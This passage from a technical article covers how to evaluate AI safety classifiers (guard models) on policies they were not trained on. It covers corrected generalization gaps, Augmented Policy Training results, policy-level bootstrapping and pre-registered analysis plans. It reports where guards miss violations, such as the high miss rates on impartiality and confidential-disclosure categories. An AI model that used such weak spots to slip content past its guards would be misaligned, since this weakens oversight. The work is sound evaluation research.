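How much each kind of error matters also depends on where the guard sits in a larger system. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then has its Safety Reasoner review the content they flag. The second stage can reverse a wrongful flag, so that error uses some extra computing time, but a violation the classifiers miss gets no review. An evaluator could reasonably accept a large *O* from the first classifier, but would still need to know it to estimate how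 much computing the system will use. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing.

A company can also express caution in the policy itself. OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A guard that blocks more under a stricter policy isn't over-enforcing, because the policy now forbids the additional content. If Attic is worried about knives, it can lower the blade limit to 5 cm, and sellers will know what to expect. A harsh guard under the 10 cm limit would instead block some permitted penknives and pass others.

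## Measuring the generalization gap and its uncertainty

A model's generalization gap is its score on seen policies minus its score on unseen ones. A guard model that scores 90% on the policies it was trained on and 80% on new ones has a gap of 10 points, but the new policies may be harder. In SafePyramid, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, nearly every model, including general models with no guard training, scored lower on policies written in invented frameworks.

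### Subtracting the base model's gap

Since both sets of policies are equally new to the base model, its own gap estimates how much harder the unseen set is:

corrected gap = (guard's seen score − guard's unseen score) − (base model's seen score − base model's unseen score)

Liu and colleagues published the scores this needs in their study of Augmented Policy Training, presented at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026. Their seen test is Aegis 2.0, with 12 familiar categories such as violence and hate. Their unseen test, FinancialRisk, has 2,333 prompts and eight categories, including misconduct and lack of impartiality in financial services. F1 scores for the yes-or-no verdict were:

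| Model | Aegis | FinancialRisk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, no guard training | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The corrected gap is 0.10, or 0.13 if the guard scored 0.62 on FinancialRisk, as the paper's prose states. Most of the guard's loss therefore can't come from harder policies. Averaged over the eight financial categories, Llama Guard missed 49% of violations and the general model missed 14%.

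ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian also lost more than the general models they were built on. The opposite happened in the pair with 1 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the general model, fell from 0.72 to 0.54, a larger drop than Llama-Guard-3-1B's, so the correction makes guard training look helpful.

That reversal may come from F1, which depends on the share of forbidden prompts. On Aegis, the small general model had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.57. If half of the test prompts are forbidden, as in Aegis's training data, the model wrongly flagged about 74% of the permitted ones. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.54 on a test with 31% forbidden prompts. At most about 38% of FinancialRisk's prompts can be forbidden, because the model caught nearly every violation there with a precision of only 0.38. The lower share of forbidden prompts could therefore explain the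 whole fall in F1. The correction is safer with balanced accuracy, or with separate over-enforcement and under-enforcement rates.

The two models in a pair should also differ only in guard training. Meta built Llama Guard from a pretrained Llama model, but the comparison uses the Instruct version, which had other training. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian come closer to meeting this condition because their developers started from the instruct models.

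The correction can also enlarge a gap. In the experiment by Hoover and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-4B trained on business rules with reasoning scored 75.4% on business rules and 68.0% on safety, a gap of about 7 points. The untrained model scored 26.7% and 41.0%, so the safety test was easier for it, and the corrected gap is about 22 points.

A small corrected gap is not a good result if the guard does badly on both sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a 2020 paper on image models, therefore requires a model to score higher on the new data than its score on the old data would predict, and also higher than the original model scores on the new data. For a guard, the second requirement means that its unseen score must be higher than the base model's. Llama-Guard-3-8B fails this requirement too, scoring 0.16 lower than its base model.

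Comparing drops in percentage points becomes misleading as scores approach 100%. Suppose a base model falls from 80% to 70% and a guard from 95% to 88%. The guard loses fewer points, but its error rate more than doubles, while the base model's grows by half. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) predicts the new score on the log-odds scale, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), from a line fitted to many models. With a single base model, the evaluator can apply its change in log-odds to the guard. This predicts 91.7% for the guard, about 4 points above its actual 88%. Applying the base model's 10-point drop predicts 85%, 3 points below the actual score. If the guard is above the prediction on one scale and below it on the other, the evaluator should report both results.

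### What Augmented Policy Training changed

Augmented Policy Training (APT) adds an altered copy of every training example. Liu and colleagues started from 24,096 Aegis prompts and changed the policy paired with each in one of two ways.

Category deletion removes between one and five categories and renumbers the rest. If the prompt breaks the policy, at least one of the categories it violates must stay. For example, a question about injecting drugs breaks category 5 of the original policy, but category 3 after the categories on sexual content and guns are deleted. A guard that has only learned "drugs are category 5" gets the category wrong. This method produced 16,344 copies.

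Guideline editing changes the guidelines so that they forbid a prompt they previously permitted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made these edits by either extending an existing category or writing a new one. For example, Aegis allows the question of whether it would be fine to eat any animal, but an added category on the treatment of animals forbids it. Of the 7,752 copies made this way, 4,788 have a new category, and about 30% of those concern manipulation.

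The results for Llama-3.2-1B, as F1 scores, were:

| Training | Verdict, Aegis | Verdict, FinancialRisk | Category, Aegis | Category, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Aegis, unaltered | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Aegis with APT | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

After ordinary training on Aegis, the model can hardly ever name the financial category that a prompt violates, and its corrected gap on that task is 0.80. Its corrected gap on the verdict is −0.02, which on its own would suggest that it generalizes well. The model probably recognizes many harmful prompts without working out which part of the new policy forbids them. APT reduces the corrected gap for categories to 0.41, which is still large.

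More data doesn't explain the improvement. Training on each example twice, without altering the policies, gave a verdict F1 of 0.67 on FinancialRisk. Category deletion alone gave 0.77, and both methods together gave 0.83.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. Gemma-2-2B trained with APT did not beat its base model on FinancialRisk. On a set of medical prompts, APT raised the small Llama model's category score only from 0.12 to 0.14. Liu and colleagues also used 800 other FinancialRisk prompts for validation while developing their models, so the policies informed development decisions even though they were absent from training.

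### Why the number of policies is the sample size

FinancialRisk has 2,333 prompts but only eight categories of violation, and the APT model's miss rate varied widely among them. The model missed 45% of the violations concerning impartiality, 50% of those concerning confidential disclosure and 32% of those concerning counterfactual narratives, but only 5–9% in each of the other five categories. More prompts from these eight categories wouldn't show whether the model would miss many violations or few in a ninth.

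Verdicts under the same policy tend to be right or wrong together, because they depend on the same definitions and exceptions. Let *m* be the number of items per policy and *r* the correlation between the results of two items under one policy. The variance of the average score is then larger than for independent items by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Economists know this as the Moulton factor, as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain. With 1,000 items spread evenly over 12 policies, *m* is 83.3. If *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 17.5, so the test is as informative as 1,000/17.5, or about 57, independent items. The table shows what happens when the test grows, for a guard with an accuracy of 80%:

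| Policies | Items | Design effect | Effective items | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 17.5 | 57 | ±10 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 34.1 | 59 | ±10 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 9.1 | 110 | ±7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 357 | ±4 |

Doubling the number of items under the same 12 policies barely reduces the margin of error, because the effective number of items can't exceed 12/0.2 = 60, however many the evaluator adds. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 100 policies reduces the margin by more than half.

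A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. At that value, the accuracy of a guard that averages 80% varies across policies with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The APT model's eight miss rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 19 points, which gives an *r* slightly above 0.2.

Corrections in other fields are often smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas with six comparisons per group, intervals widened by 11–27%. Policy benchmarks often have dozens or hundreds of items per policy, so even a modest correlation among those items matters more. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, and policy benchmarks should do the same.

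### A bootstrap that resamples whole policies

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test results. The usual version draws single items and so treats them as independent. To generalize to other policies, it has to draw policies:

1. Group the results by policy, keeping the guard's and the base model's verdicts together. If several policies are variants of one another, treat the whole policy family as one unit.
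2. From the *K* unseen policies, draw *K* at random with replacement. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Include every item of each drawn policy, and include them twice if the policy was drawn twice.
4. Draw from the seen policies in the same way.
5. Compute all four scores and the corrected gap from this draw.
6. Repeat 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected gaps form a 95% interval.

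Step 5 matters because subtracting the endpoints of the four scores' separate intervals does not give an interval for the gap. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about aerial video, recomputes each derived score within every draw for this reason.

If the same messages appear under several policies, as in flip pairs, results for the same message are also correlated. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a correction for both kinds of grouping, which adds the variance from each and subtracts the part counted twice.

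Even this bootstrap is unreliable with few policies, because it can only resample the policies in the test. Suppose one real policy in 20 is an allow-list that the guard always misreads. A random set of 12 policies has a 54% chance of containing no such policy, in which case no resample can reveal the problem. The bootstrap also underestimates ordinary variation in small samples. With 12 policies of equal size, its interval for an average is about 15% narrower than one based on the *t* distribution, which accounts for the variation being estimated from only 12 values.

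*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that analyse industrial data, reports a similar problem. With 12 groups, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value only 91% of the time, compared with 93–95% for a *t* interval. For the APT model's eight financial categories, the *t* interval for the average miss rate is 4% to 36%. Treating every violation as independent would give a margin of only about ±3 percentage points.

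Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, drawn from a common distribution. In their simulations with grouped questions, only this method gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The main simulations favoured it by drawing the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes, although it still mostly performed well when they changed that distribution. It is a sensible second method for a test with 10 or 20 policies, but it can't supply information about kinds of policy that the test lacks.

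No fixed number of policies guarantees that these methods are reliable. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, 20 groups can be enough in very favourable cases, while 200 can be too few if one group is much larger than the rest. Evaluators should therefore keep the policies similar in size and recompute the result with each policy left out in turn. For example, leaving out the confidential disclosure policy lowers the APT model's average miss rate from 20% to 16%. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), which had only five datasets, relied on this kind of check rather than on its bootstrap intervals, even though the intervals were narrow.

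### Comparing two models on the same policies

The difference between two guards' scores on the same policies can be estimated more precisely than either score, because a hard policy usually lowers both. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.8 across policies, the standard error of their difference is √(25 + 25 − 2 × 0.8 × 25), or 3.2 points. If the guards were tested on separate, independently sampled policies, it would be 7.1 points.

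The two trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B show the benefit. Their miss rates on FinancialRisk, in per cent, were:

| Category | Ordinary training | APT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 92 | 45 | 47 |
| Confidential disclosure | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| Counterfactual narrative | 67 | 32 | 35 |
| Defamation | 43 | 8 | 35 |
| Inappropriate language | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Financial misconduct | 29 | 9 | 20 |
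| Personal information | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Social media headline risk | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The average difference is 23 points, with a *t* interval from 10 to 36. A sign-flip test requires fewer assumptions. If the two training methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, and all eight have the same sign in only two, so *p* = 2/256, or 0.008. APT clearly reduced missed violations across these categories. It also raised wrongful flags from 4 to 59, but those 59 are at most about 4% of the permitted prompts.

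With five policies, the smallest possible *p* in this test is 2/32, or 0.06, so even a guard that wins on every policy can't reach the usual 5% threshold. Leaderboards need even more policies. Ten models make 45 pairs, and Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, requires the smallest *p* to be below 0.0011. Eight categories can't produce a value that low. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for such tests, to compare nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with over 14,000 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

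An evaluator can estimate in advance how many policies they need. If the difference between two guards varies across policies with a standard deviation of 15 points, close to the figure in the table above, detecting an average difference of 5 points with 80% probability takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15²/5², or 71 policies. For an average difference of 10 points, 18 policies are nearly enough.

### Other splits, training runs and prompts

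None of these intervals accounts for the choice of which policy families to withhold from training. The developer for the six trading sites withheld insults and medicines, but could have withheld weapons and counterfeits. Three training runs, each withholding a different pair of the six families, would test every family once. If the corrected gaps were 3, 8 and 16 points, the average would be 9, but a developer who had made only one of the runs could have reported any of the three. The runs are not independent, because any two of them share two training families, so dividing the standard deviation of the three gaps by √3 would overstate the precision of the average.

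Some of the variation may come from training itself, and repeating each training run with a new random seed shows how much. Averaging several answers per item reduces the random variation between identical runs, but those answers still count as one item and add no policies. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to make answers more stable, because that can change the score being measured.

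The prompt needs a similar check. Liu and colleagues gave each guard its official prompt and gave the general models a different one, with instructions to answer in a fixed JSON format. This is fair to each guard, but the corrected gap includes any effect of the prompts. If another prompt lowered the 8B general model's score on FinancialRisk from 0.81 to 0.75 without changing its Aegis score, Llama Guard's corrected gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04.

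*DMAIC-Bench* shows that the effect of prompt wording varies between models. It tested two wordings of an instruction telling agents that stopping an invalid analysis counted as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra behaved almost identically under both, while DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly stopped in 19% of cases with one and 28% with the other. A guard evaluation should test each guard with its official prompt and at least two prompts shared by all the models, and report the corrected gap under each. The evaluator should choose the main prompt using the seen policies, because choosing the one that works best on the unseen policies would tune the model to the test.

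### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator who has already seen the results can nearly always find a prompt, a measure or a reason to drop a policy that makes the gap smaller. A dated plan, written before any model runs on the unseen policies, prevents most of this. It should name the withheld families, the main measure, the prompts, the treatment of refusals and ambiguous items, the unit of resampling, and every planned comparison. The evaluator can test the analysis code on seen policies first. Analyses added later are still worth reporting if the evaluator labels them exploratory.

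The plan also has to state what would count as "no gap". Suppose the corrected gap is 6 points, with an interval from −4 to 16. The interval includes zero, but also a loss that would matter to any company. To claim that a guard generalizes, the evaluator should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 5 points, and require the whole interval to lie below it. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), a study of how to assign questions to cheaper or more expensive models, fixed its decision rule in advance. It still did not claim that its method was no worse than the alternative, because it had neither justified such a margin nor designed the test with enough power. It also marks zero-width intervals as degenerate. If two guards give the same verdict on every item from all 12 policies, every bootstrap draw shows a difference of exactly zero, but the guards may still differ on a thirteenth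 policy.
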